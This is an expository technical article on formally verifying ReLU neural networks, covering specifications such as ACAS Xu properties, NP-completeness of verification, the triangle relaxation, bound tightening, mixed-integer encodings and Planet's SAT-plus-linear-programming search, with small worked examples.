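# Formal verification of ReLU neural networks with convex relaxations and phase assignments

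## The verification problem and why it is hard

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network behaves as required on every input from a chosen set. Engineers usually test a network on sample inputs, but the inputs of interest usually form a continuum, so infinitely many go untested, and a slight change to an input can flip the network's answer. Verification tools, or verifiers, analyze the network's weights instead. Much of the research concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. These networks are common in practice and piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into regions, and on each region the network computes a linear function plus a constant.

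A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers from the inputs to the outputs, without loops. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, called the bias, to get its pre-activation z. It then outputs a = max(z, 0). The units in the last layer usually skip that step and output z directly. Training determines the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

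The function max(z, 0) has two straight pieces, and the *phase* of a ReLU is the piece it uses for a given input. The ReLU is active if z ≥ 0, and then a = z. It is inactive if z ≤ 0, and then a = 0. At z = 0 both conditions hold, so either phase is valid. Ehlers (2017) uses the same convention in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. A *phase assignment* picks a phase for some of the ReLUs (partial) or all of them (complete).

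### What verifiers check

A verifier needs a *specification*: the allowed inputs, together with the outputs that would count as a violation. Linear inequalities usually describe both.

A classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has one input per pixel and ten outputs, one score per digit, and it answers with the highest-scoring digit. A network that labels an image as a 7 is *locally robust* at that image with radius ε if it still answers 7 for every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. These images form a box defined by two inequalities per pixel. A violation is any image in the box on which some other digit scores at least as high as the digit 7, so a verifier can run one search for each of the nine other digits. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, sets tasks of this kind, each with one image, one ε and a time limit (Ladner,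 Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The second case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these prototype networks as the test case in *Reluplex*, and the networks have been a benchmark for verifiers ever since. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs, which are the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, and the speeds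 of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs score the advisories "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

One of Katz and colleagues' ten properties covers an intruder that is straight ahead and closing in. The distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle to the intruder is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, the intruder's relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and the two aircraft fly at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. A violation is an input within these ranges for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than each of the other four advisories. Because all four inequalities must hold for the same input, a single search is enough to check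 the property.

A specification can itself be wrong. Another of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The property failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample to a different property exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

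### Proof by failed search

The statement to prove begins with "for every allowed input". A program cannot check infinitely many inputs one by one, and testing a large sample does not prove the statement. Developers tested an earlier version of the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this proves nothing about the inputs in between. Verifiers therefore work with the negation, "there is an allowed input whose output is a violation". This is a system of constraints in finitely many unknowns, namely the inputs, the z and a of every ReLU, and the outputs. Any solution is a *counterexample*, which anyone can check by running the network on it. If the verifier shows that the system has no solution, the property holds for every allowed input. A solver result of "satisfiable" therefore means that the property is violated, and "unsatisfiable" means that it is proven.

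A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proven. It is *complete* if it decides every instance given enough time. An *incomplete* verifier may return "unknown". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Finding some counterexamples by random search is also easy. The hard part is giving definite answers on many instances without error.

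These definitions assume exact arithmetic, but fast implementations round their results. Katz and colleagues prove that their procedure is sound and complete, but acknowledge that their floating-point program does not guarantee soundness. The network's own calculations are also rounded, so an input whose output is very close to the limit may be a counterexample under one order of operations but not another.

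### A network small enough to check by hand

The example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, two ReLUs and one output:

- z1 = x1 + x2 and a1 = max(z1, 0)
- z2 = x1 − x2 and a2 = max(z2, 0)
- y = a1 + a2

The property is that y stays below 2.5, so a counterexample would be an allowed input with y ≥ 2.5.

Both z1 and z2 range from −2 to 2. The *bounds* of z are numbers l and u proven to satisfy l ≤ z ≤ u for all allowed inputs. Here, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs. A ReLU is *unstable* if l < 0 < u, because its bounds allow either phase. If l were 0 or more, the ReLU would be active on every allowed input, and the verifier could treat it as linear.

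The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 are the two diagonals of the input square. They cut it into four triangles, one for each complete phase assignment:

```
 x2
  1 +-----------------------+
    | \                   / |
    |   \  y = x1 + x2  /   |
    |     \           /     |
    |       \       /       |
    |         \   /         |
  0 |   y = 0   X  y = 2x1  |
    |         /   \         |
    |       /       \       |
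    |     /           \     |
    |   /  y = x1 - x2  \   |
    | /                   \ |
 -1 +-----------------------+
   -1           0           1   x1
```

A linear function on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner, so it is enough to look at the corners.

| ReLU 1 | ReLU 2 | Triangle | y in the triangle | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | right | 2x1 | 2, along the edge x1 = 1 |
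| active | inactive | top | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| inactive | active | bottom | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| inactive | inactive | left | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of y is 2, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5. A verifier can verify the property by proving any upper bound on y below 2.5, without finding the exact maximum.

### Fixed phases leave a linear program

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. Once a verifier has fixed the phase of a ReLU, it can replace a = max(z, 0) with the linear constraints z ≥ 0 and a = z if the ReLU is active, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0 if it is inactive. When all phases are fixed, every constraint is linear, so the verifier can check whether a counterexample exists under this phase assignment by solving a *linear program*.

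A linear program consists of linear inequalities and equations over real variables and a linear objective to maximise or minimise. A solver returns the best solution or reports that none exists. The constraints define a flat-sided body. The simplex algorithm moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the objective where it can, until no neighbouring corner is better. On contrived problems it may visit exponentially many corners. Other algorithms guarantee polynomial time, but Ehlers notes that simplex is often faster in practice. To show that a program has no solution, a solver combines the constraints into a contradiction. For instance, in the top triangle of the example, y = x1 + x2, so adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

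One linear program takes little compute, but verification may require one for each complete phase assignment, and n unstable ReLUs allow up to 2^n assignments. The example network has up to four, and an ACAS Xu network has up to about 2 × 10^90 if all 300 of its ReLUs are unstable. Not all of these need occur. Suppose the example network had a third ReLU with z3 = x1. Since z1 + z2 = 2x1, the third ReLU would be active whenever the first two are both active and inactive whenever they are both inactive, except that at x1 = 0 it could count as either. The regions for two of the eight assignments therefore shrink to the single point (0, 0), leaving six proper regions.

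A *SAT solver* can keep track of which combinations of phases remain possible. It is a program that decides whether a set of Boolean variables can be assigned values that make a formula true. The formula is a list of *clauses*, each an "or" of variables and negated variables, and every clause has to be true. The solver sets one variable at a time. After each choice it performs *unit propagation*. If all parts of a clause but one are false, the last one has to be true, so the solver sets it. If every part of a clause becomes false, the solver *backtracks*, undoing earlier choices. Modern solvers also perform *clause learning*, in which they work out which choices caused the conflict and add a new clause that forbids that combination.

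Let p1, p2 and p3 mean that ReLUs 1, 2 and 3 are active, and consider the clauses (not p1 or p2), (not p1 or not p2 or p3) and (not p2 or not p3). If the solver sets p1 to true, the first clause forces p2 and the second then forces p3, which makes the third clause false. The solver therefore learns the clause (not p1). If the solver had first guessed the phases of twenty unrelated ReLUs, the learned clause would still contain only p1, and it would prevent the same conflict under all of the roughly one million combinations of those phases. Ehlers's verifier, Planet, combines a SAT solver that proposes phases with a linear program solver that checks them.

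### NP-completeness

Probably no method avoids exponential search on every network. Katz and colleagues stated that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) agreed with the claim but found and repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof.

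The first half has to show that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the obvious certificate, the counterexample itself. But a counterexample consists of real numbers, and they gave no argument that some counterexample has few enough digits to write down and check in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead used the phase assignment, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked by solving one linear program. In the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out that the bound on the digits also follows, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one of polynomial size.

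The second half translates a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three parts each, such as (A or B or C), (not A or B or not C), (not B or C or D), and the task is to find values that make all of them true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three kinds of building block:

- "not p" becomes 1 − p.
- "p or q or r" becomes 1 − max(1 − p − q − r, 0). This is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
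- "and" becomes the sum of the clause values. With m clauses, the sum is m exactly when every clause is true.

With B true and the rest false, the three clauses above give 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 2. Making D true as well raises the output to 3. If each input must be 0 or 1, finding an input with output 3 therefore means finding a satisfying assignment.

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and the original construction failed on such inputs. If every input is ½, each clause adds up to 1½ and comes out as true, whatever the formula. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude these inputs with an extra block that computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), for a small ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. But every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement. At x = ½, for example, the output is 0. Sälzer and Lange replaced the block with one that computes max(½ − x, 0)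 + max(x − ½, 0) − ½, which is the distance of x from ½, minus ½. This is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the same flaw slightly differently in a later version of their article.

Verification is hard even for very simple networks. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, Sälzer and Lange build a network with a single hidden layer of 2n + m ReLUs and one output, y. The output is the sum of the inputs' distances from ½, minus max(1 − p − q − r, 0) for each clause. On inputs between 0 and 1, the sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The subtracted terms lower the output whenever a clause is false. So the property "y stays below n/2", which has the same form as the one for the example network, holds exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends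 the hardness result for one-layer, one-output networks to any fixed threshold and any input set that contains an open region, however small.

Verification can still be hard when a network has few inputs. A network with ℓ layers (counting the output layer), at most n ReLUs per hidden layer and d inputs has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions, which a verifier can check one by one. For an ACAS Xu network, with fifty ReLUs in each of six hidden layers and five inputs, this bound is roughly 10^51. That is far smaller than the 2^300 possible phase assignments, but still too many regions to check. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that in the worst case no algorithm does essentially better than this enumeration, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes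 exponential time.

### What this means for trained networks

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the hard cases built from 3-SAT formulas do not depend on weights that fit together exactly. The proof adds random noise to every weight and bias in networks that encode two kinds of formula, those with a satisfying assignment and those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The gap in output between the two kinds grows in proportion to the number of clauses m, and for small enough noise it exceeds the combined effect of all the perturbed weights. With a standard deviation of 2^−11, the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all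 of NP in polynomial time. Nobody trains a network to encode a 3-SAT formula, however, and Soltanalian expressly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Because verification is NP-complete, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some family of networks if P ≠ NP, but this does not establish whether any network in use belongs to such a family. The result does not apply to incomplete verifiers, which can stop early and answer "unknown". On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that after they had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often fixed the phases of all the others.

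Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, and the same argument applies if only the unstable ReLUs are counted. If all but ten of a network's million ReLUs are stable on the allowed inputs, verification needs at most 1,024 linear programs. The number of unstable ReLUs depends on both the network and the specification. A small box around one image may leave few ReLUs unstable. The ACAS Xu property that rules out strong turns at large vertical separation allows every direction and nearly the full range of speeds and distances, and Katz and colleagues' attempt to verify it timed out.

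## The triangle relaxation and the linear program it gives

A verifier cannot check 2^300 phase assignments one at a time, so it needs a way to rule out many of them together. A *relaxation* is a convex set that contains every combination of values the network can produce, along with some it cannot. If no point in the set violates the property, the network satisfies it under every phase assignment. A violating point does not prove that the network violates the property, because the network may be unable to produce those values.

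### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation gives each number in the network its own range and ignores how the numbers depend on each other. Interval arithmetic computes these ranges layer by layer. To get the lower bound l of a weighted sum z, it uses the smallest value of each input with a positive weight and the largest value of each input with a negative weight, then adds the bias. For the upper bound u it does the opposite. The ReLU's output then lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0), and the next layer uses this range to compute its own. The network's inputs need finite ranges, but these are usually known. Pixel values, for instance, lie between 0 and 1.

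In the example network, both z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2], so a1 and a2 lie in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. The property requires y to stay below 2.5, so these bounds don't prove it. For y to reach 4, a1 and a2 would both have to equal 2. The first requires x2 = 1 and the second requires x2 = −1, but the intervals no longer include this dependence on x2.

### The triangle

Ehlers keeps the connection between z and a. Between l and u, the graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). Three inequalities enclose it:

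- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two hold because a is the larger of z and 0. The third describes the straight line through the end points (l, 0) and (u, u). Since max(z, 0) is a convex function, its graph never rises above a line that joins two of its points, so the inequality holds everywhere between l and u. For l = −2 and u = 2 it becomes a ≤ z/2 + 1:

```
                                *  (2, 2)
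                            . /
                        .   /
                    .     /
  a ≤ z/2 + 1   .       /   a ≥ z
            .         /
        .           /
    .             /
*===============*
(-2, 0)  a ≥ 0  (0, 0)
```

This *triangle relaxation* is the convex hull of the graph. The triangle is convex and contains the graph, and its three corners lie on the graph, so any convex set that contains the graph also contains the triangle. No convex relaxation that considers only the z and a of one ReLU can be tighter, though relaxations that treat several neurons or a neuron's inputs jointly can be.

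The triangle is loosest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows any value up to −ul/(u − l). With l = −2 and u = 2, this maximum error is 1. It approaches 0 as either bound approaches 0, so the relaxation's accuracy depends on how tight the bounds are.

### A linear program for the whole network

The verifier collects the constraints for all neurons. Each input has its range, and each z equals its weighted sum plus the bias. Each unstable ReLU contributes its three inequalities, while a stable one contributes a = z or a = 0. These constraints are all linear, and their number grows in proportion to the size of the network instead of doubling with each ReLU. A solver can then maximise y, or add the violation as a constraint and check whether any solution remains.

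In the example, the upper edges of the triangles give a1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and a2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Adding them gives

y = a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2,

because z1 + z2 = 2x1. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. That is better than 4 but still above 2.5. The linear program does reach 3, for instance at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with a1 = a2 = 1.5. The real network has a1 = a2 = 1 there, so this solution is not a counterexample.

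### Tightening the bounds with the specification

Ehlers derives tighter bounds from the same constraints by assuming that a counterexample exists. The verifier adds the property's violation to the linear program as a constraint, then minimises and maximises every variable. The resulting bounds hold for all counterexamples, though not necessarily for all inputs. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, so the verifier rebuilds the linear program and can repeat the process. If the program ever has no solution, there is no counterexample.

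For the example network, the violation is y ≥ 2.5. Together with y ≤ x1 + 2, this forces x1 ≥ 0.5. Since x2 is at least −1, z1 = x1 + x2 is now at least −0.5, and so is z2 = x1 − x2. The upper bounds remain at 2. With l = −0.5 and u = 2, the upper edge of each triangle becomes a ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and therefore

y ≤ 0.8(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

A counterexample would need y ≥ 2.5, so none exists and the property is proven. The verifier proved this without choosing a phase for either ReLU, and both are still unstable at the end. The calculation only covers inputs that satisfy y ≥ 2.5 in the relaxation, so it shows that y < 2.5 over the whole input square, but not that y ≤ 2.4 there.

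One round is not always enough. For the stricter property that y stays below 2.1, the same calculation takes four:

| Round | Smallest x1 for a counterexample | New bounds on z1 and z2 | New upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | [−0.90, 2] | 2.62 |
| 2 | 0.62 | [−0.38, 2] | 2.32 |
| 3 | 0.87 | [−0.13, 2] | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.99 | [−0.01, 2] | 2.01 |

On this network, the verifier can prove any limit above the true maximum of 2 with enough rounds of tightening. On larger networks, the bounds can stop improving before a contradiction appears, and the verifier then has to start fixing phases. Planet runs the tightening once, before it starts searching over phases. It stops when the bounds change by less than 1.0 in total, or after 5,000 updates, provided that it has updated every node's bounds at least three times.

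Ehlers also gave the resulting constraints to two general-purpose solvers: Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, and Yices, which handles formulas that mix logic and linear arithmetic. The 500 test problems came from a small network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Without the extra constraints, both solvers were too slow to be practical. With them, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most problems, even counting the time to compute the constraints. Yices also became faster but remained slower than Planet, partly because it uses exact arithmetic. Much of the benefit therefore came from the relaxation itself.

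If a verifier computes bounds without the specification, the bounds of each layer depend only on earlier layers, and one pass from input to output computes them all. Using the specification also sends information backwards from the output. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) points out that the bounds of a layer may then depend on those of later layers, so a verifier has to go over the network repeatedly.

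*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, applies the same idea with less computation. It starts from a linear bound on the output in terms of the inputs, which bound-propagation methods such as CROWN produce without a linear program solver. In the example, y ≤ x1 + 2 is such a bound. A counterexample needs x1 + 2 ≥ 2.5, so the method shrinks the input box to x1 ≥ 0.5, using a simple formula for each input. It then recomputes the ranges of z from the smaller box, which again gives [−0.5, 2]. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, clipping reduced the number of subproblems in the verifier's search from 7.2 million to 3.1 million.

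### The exact mixed-integer encoding

The triangle also arises from an exact description of the ReLU. A *mixed-integer linear program* is a linear program in which some variables have to be whole numbers. For each unstable ReLU, the encoding adds a variable δ that is either 0 or 1 and stands for the phase:

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes a ≤ z. Together with a ≥ z this gives a = z, and a ≥ 0 then makes z non-negative, so the ReLU is active. The remaining constraint, a ≤ u, holds anyway. If δ = 0, then a ≤ 0 and a ≥ 0 give a = 0, and a ≥ z makes z non-positive, so the ReLU is inactive. The last constraint becomes a ≤ z − l, which holds because z is at least l. The constraints therefore allow exactly the points on the ReLU's graph.

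Solvers for such programs begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. To see what this allows, multiply a ≤ uδ by −l and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ) by u. Both factors are positive. Adding the results gives

−la + ua ≤ −luδ + uz − lu(1 − δ) = uz − lu.

The terms with δ cancel, and dividing by u − l leaves a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of the triangle. Conversely, every point in the triangle satisfies the constraints if δ = a/u. Dropping the whole-number requirement therefore gives exactly the triangle relaxation. In the false solution with y = 3, each ReLU has z = 1 and a = 1.5, which forces δ = 0.75. A solver removes such fractional values by splitting into the cases δ = 0 and δ = 1, with a new linear program for each.

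### The verifier of Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake

Several groups had already verified networks with mixed-integer programs, and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) showed how much this approach depends on the bounds. Its verifier introduces a δ only for unstable ReLUs, so better bounds mean fewer binary variables as well as smaller triangles. The verifier first computes bounds with interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs to tighten l and u only for ReLUs whose phase those bounds don't determine. It never needs these linear programs in the first layer, because interval arithmetic is already exact there when the inputs vary independently.

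Tjeng and colleagues removed design choices one at a time to measure what each contributed. The test was to verify an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs when each pixel of an input image could change by at most ε = 0.1.

| Version | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| Full method | 3.5 s |
| Linear programs from the start, without intervals first | 7.8 s |
| Bounds computed once for all possible images | 58 s |
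| Symmetric bounds −M and M, with M the larger of −l and u | 4,598 s |

The third row leaves out about an hour of initial work on the reusable bounds. The last row shows the drawback of symmetric bounds, a shortcut that three earlier verifiers had taken. In the example, symmetric bounds would widen the tightened range [−0.5, 2] back to [−2, 2] and raise the upper bound on y from 2.4 back to 3.

The full method decided every test image for this network. It found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved the rest robust. Previously, the best attack had succeeded on 4.11%, and the best proof method had shown that at most 5.82% were vulnerable. For over 95% of the images, the solver did not branch on any δ. Tjeng and colleagues also report that their method is two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, the simplex-based verifier of Katz and colleagues, at finding the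 smallest change that fools a network. However, they took Reluplex's times from another paper, so the comparison is rough.

The number of ReLUs in a network turned out to be a poor guide to its difficulty:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable on average | Wrong labels ruled out by bounds, of 9 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST convolutional, trained on a bound from linear programming | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
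| MNIST convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained on a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10 residual, trained on a bound from linear programming | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

The first two networks differ only in their training. The verifier can rule out a wrong label if the bounds show that its score is always below another label's, which leaves fewer comparisons. The network with 500 ReLUs was the hardest of the four, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 16% of the images. When Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero, that share fell to 3%, while the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

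The CIFAR-10 network was several orders of magnitude larger than any that a complete verifier had handled before, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of its images. But the training that made so many of its ReLUs stable also left it with a test error of 73%. The result shows that a complete verifier can handle 100,000 ReLUs when almost all of them are stable, but not that it can do so for an accurate classifier of that size.

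Current tools still use the encoding, mostly for small networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, uses it for smaller networks, with bounds from its own propagation method. Bright can pass parts of a problem to a mixed-integer solver, and vibecheck, which came second, also includes one. Researchers also use the encoding to get exact answers for comparison. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested a tighter relaxation against the exact optimum on 100 ReLU networks. They noted that the exhaustive search becomes intractable on larger instances.

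### Why depth makes the relaxation worse

Errors in one layer enlarge the triangles in the next. Suppose the example network had another ReLU with input z3 = y − 2. The true y never exceeds 2, so this ReLU is always inactive and its output a3 is always 0. The linear program allows y up to 3, which gives z3 the range [−2, 1]. The ReLU then looks unstable, and the relaxation allows a3 to be as large as 1. If the following layer multiplies a3 by 10, the error grows to 10.

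Better triangles in the last layer would not reduce the error, because it comes from a point that the earlier relaxation added. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that every relaxation that works one layer at a time has this problem, even if it uses the tightest convex set for each whole layer, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

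The severity of the problem in practice depends on the network and on the bounds, and it is worst with interval arithmetic. For a network with two linear layers, random weights and 500 hidden units, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates that the exact output range is on average about 0.056 times as wide as the interval bounds, and that this ratio falls exponentially with depth. The calculation applies to networks before training, and trained weights can behave differently.

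In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) trained 96 MNIST networks and compared linear programming bounds with exact bounds from mixed-integer programs. The two were close overall, although the relative gap grew exponentially from layer to layer. In the worst case, a network with ten hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, the linear programming bound was only twice the exact one. The 96 networks were regularised and pruned, which makes tight bounds easier to compute.

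A moderate error in the bounds can still greatly affect whether a property can be proved. On small MNIST networks not trained for robustness, Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact size of the smallest pixel change that causes a misclassification with the size that incomplete methods could prove safe. The size proved safe by the best incomplete method was less than half the exact size, and the gap was larger for deeper networks.

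### The cost of the linear programs

Tightening every bound takes two linear programs per neuron, one to minimise z and one to maximise it. One pass over an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs takes 600 programs. For the CIFAR-10 network above, it would take about 215,000 if interval bounds fixed none of the phases. The programs also get larger with depth, because each one includes all the layers before its neuron. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) identifies this poor scaling as the main drawback of the approach. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) limits the size of each problem by working on a few consecutive layers at a time.

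On 1,080 trained networks, *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) found that the main mixed-integer problem took on average 57% as long to solve (a geometric mean) with linear programming bounds as with interval bounds. That average covers only problems that the solver finished with both kinds of bounds, and the tighter linear programming bounds hardly increased the number it could finish within the time limit.

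Badilla and colleagues found that the best choice of bounds depends on the network's depth. In shallow networks, very crude bounds worked about as well as any. In the deepest ones, exact bounds gave the best results, although the one-hour limit for each verification problem did not include the time spent computing them. They suggest using crude bounds for the first layers, bounds from linear programs for the middle layers and exact bounds for the last layers.

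Searching over phases multiplies the work of computing bounds, because each new case allows tighter bounds throughout the network. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, one round of bound tightening with Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, even with each solve cut off after ten steps of the simplex algorithm. Their routine took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor and was about as accurate. It avoids general linear programs by adjusting the weight of one constraint at a time, which leaves a problem that sorting can solve. Most verifiers that search over phases compute the bounds on hidden layers once at the start and then improve only the bound on the output, since hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude.

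## Guessing phases and checking them with a SAT solver and linear programs

If bound tightening alone does not prove the property, Planet starts its search over phases. Ehlers arranges the SAT solver and the linear program solver in a loop:

1. The SAT solver works out what follows from its clauses and undoes earlier choices that conflict with them.
2. A fast pass over the network looks for further phases that the chosen ones imply. If there are any, Planet goes back to step 1.
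3. A linear program checks the phases chosen so far. If it has no solution, Planet adds a clause that forbids them and goes back to step 1.
4. If the program has a solution and every unit has a phase, Planet reports a counterexample.
5. If some units still have no phase, the SAT solver chooses one more phase and the loop starts again.

If the clauses ever contradict each other, no phase assignment is left and the property is proven.

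### Phases as Boolean variables

Each ReLU has two Boolean variables, one for "active" and one for "inactive", and two clauses that make exactly one of them true. At z = 0 both phases are valid, so requiring exactly one excludes no counterexamples. A single variable would be enough for a ReLU, but using one variable per phase also works for max-pooling units, which have one phase per input. In the examples below, p1 again means that ReLU 1 is active, and "not p1" means that it is inactive.

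At the start, the SAT solver has only these clauses, which contain nothing about the weights. Any choice of phases satisfies them. The solver can rule out phases only by using clauses that Planet adds during the search.

Planet uses the SAT solver Minisat, with a main loop that Ehlers rewrote. Minisat's general-purpose heuristics decide which variable to set next, and Planet has no rule of its own for picking a promising ReLU. After each choice, Planet also runs a plain SAT solver to check whether any complete assignment still satisfies all the clauses, because unit propagation can miss a contradiction. For example, the clauses (p1 or p2), (p1 or not p2), (not p1 or p2) and (not p1 or not p2) cannot all be true, but each has two unset variables, so there is nothing to propagate. If the check fails, Planet reverses its latest choice. These checks involve only Boolean variables, and Planet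 spends most of its time on linear programs.

### Phases implied by other phases

Fixing one phase narrows the range of other values, which can determine other phases without solving a linear program. For example, if the example network has a third ReLU with input z3 = y − 2, interval arithmetic gives z3 a range of [−2, 2]. If the SAT solver makes ReLU 1 inactive, a1 is 0 and a2 is at most 2, so y is at most 2. Then z3 is at most 0, so ReLU 3 is also inactive. Planet passes this implication to the SAT solver as the clause (p1 or not p3).

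The same reasoning works backwards from the output. Suppose the bounds include the violation, so that y lies in [2.5, 4]. Since a1 is at most 2, a2 must be at least 0.5, so ReLU 2 must be active. Ehlers illustrates both directions with a max-pooling unit that copies the larger of two ReLU outputs. If the first ReLU is inactive and the second always outputs at least 0.1, the pooling unit must copy the second. If the first ReLU is inactive and the pooling unit's output must lie between 0.5 and 0.7, the second ReLU must be active.

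Such a pass takes time proportional to the size of the network, far less than a linear program. Planet alternates it with unit propagation until neither finds anything new. But when both ReLUs in the example are active, the intervals still allow y = 4, and only the linear program rules out a violation.

### The linear program for a partial assignment

The program starts with the relaxation of the whole network, including the violation as a constraint. For each ReLU with a chosen phase, Planet has to add:

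- if it is inactive, a = 0 and z ≤ 0
- if it is active, a ≤ z

For the active phase, adding a ≤ z gives a = z and makes z non-negative, because the relaxation already contains a ≥ z and a ≥ 0. Ehlers prints a ≥ z instead, which adds nothing to the relaxation. With both ReLUs of the example active, that version would still allow the false solution x1 = 1, x2 = 0, a1 = a2 = 1.5 with y = 3, and Planet would report it as a counterexample. The mistake is probably only in the text, because Planet's verdicts in the experiments agreed with those of the general-purpose solver Yices.

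A ReLU is relaxed to a triangle until its phase is chosen. Choosing a phase replaces the triangle with one of its two lower sides, either the segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) for the inactive phase or the segment from (0, 0) to (u, u) for the active phase. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), which calls the triangle the "Planet relaxation", shows that choosing a phase is equivalent to changing a bound in the triangle's inequalities. Setting u to 0 makes the ReLU inactive, and setting l to 0 makes it active. In the mixed-integer encoding, these changes correspond to δ = 0 and δ = 1.

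The line segments for a ReLU's two phases both lie inside its triangle relaxation, so any solution for an assignment is also a solution for every partial assignment contained in it. If a partial assignment has no solution, then neither do its extensions. In a network with 300 unstable ReLUs, one infeasible choice of ten phases therefore eliminates 2^290 complete assignments. If a partial assignment has a solution, the search has to continue, because the solution may give a ReLU an output that the triangle allows but the network cannot produce.

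Once every unit has a phase, the linear program contains no triangle relaxations. In any solution, each ReLU has a = z with z ≥ 0 or a = 0 with z ≤ 0, so a = max(z, 0) holds exactly. The values in the solution are therefore those the network computes for this input. Since the input is allowed and the output violates the property, the solution is a real counterexample.
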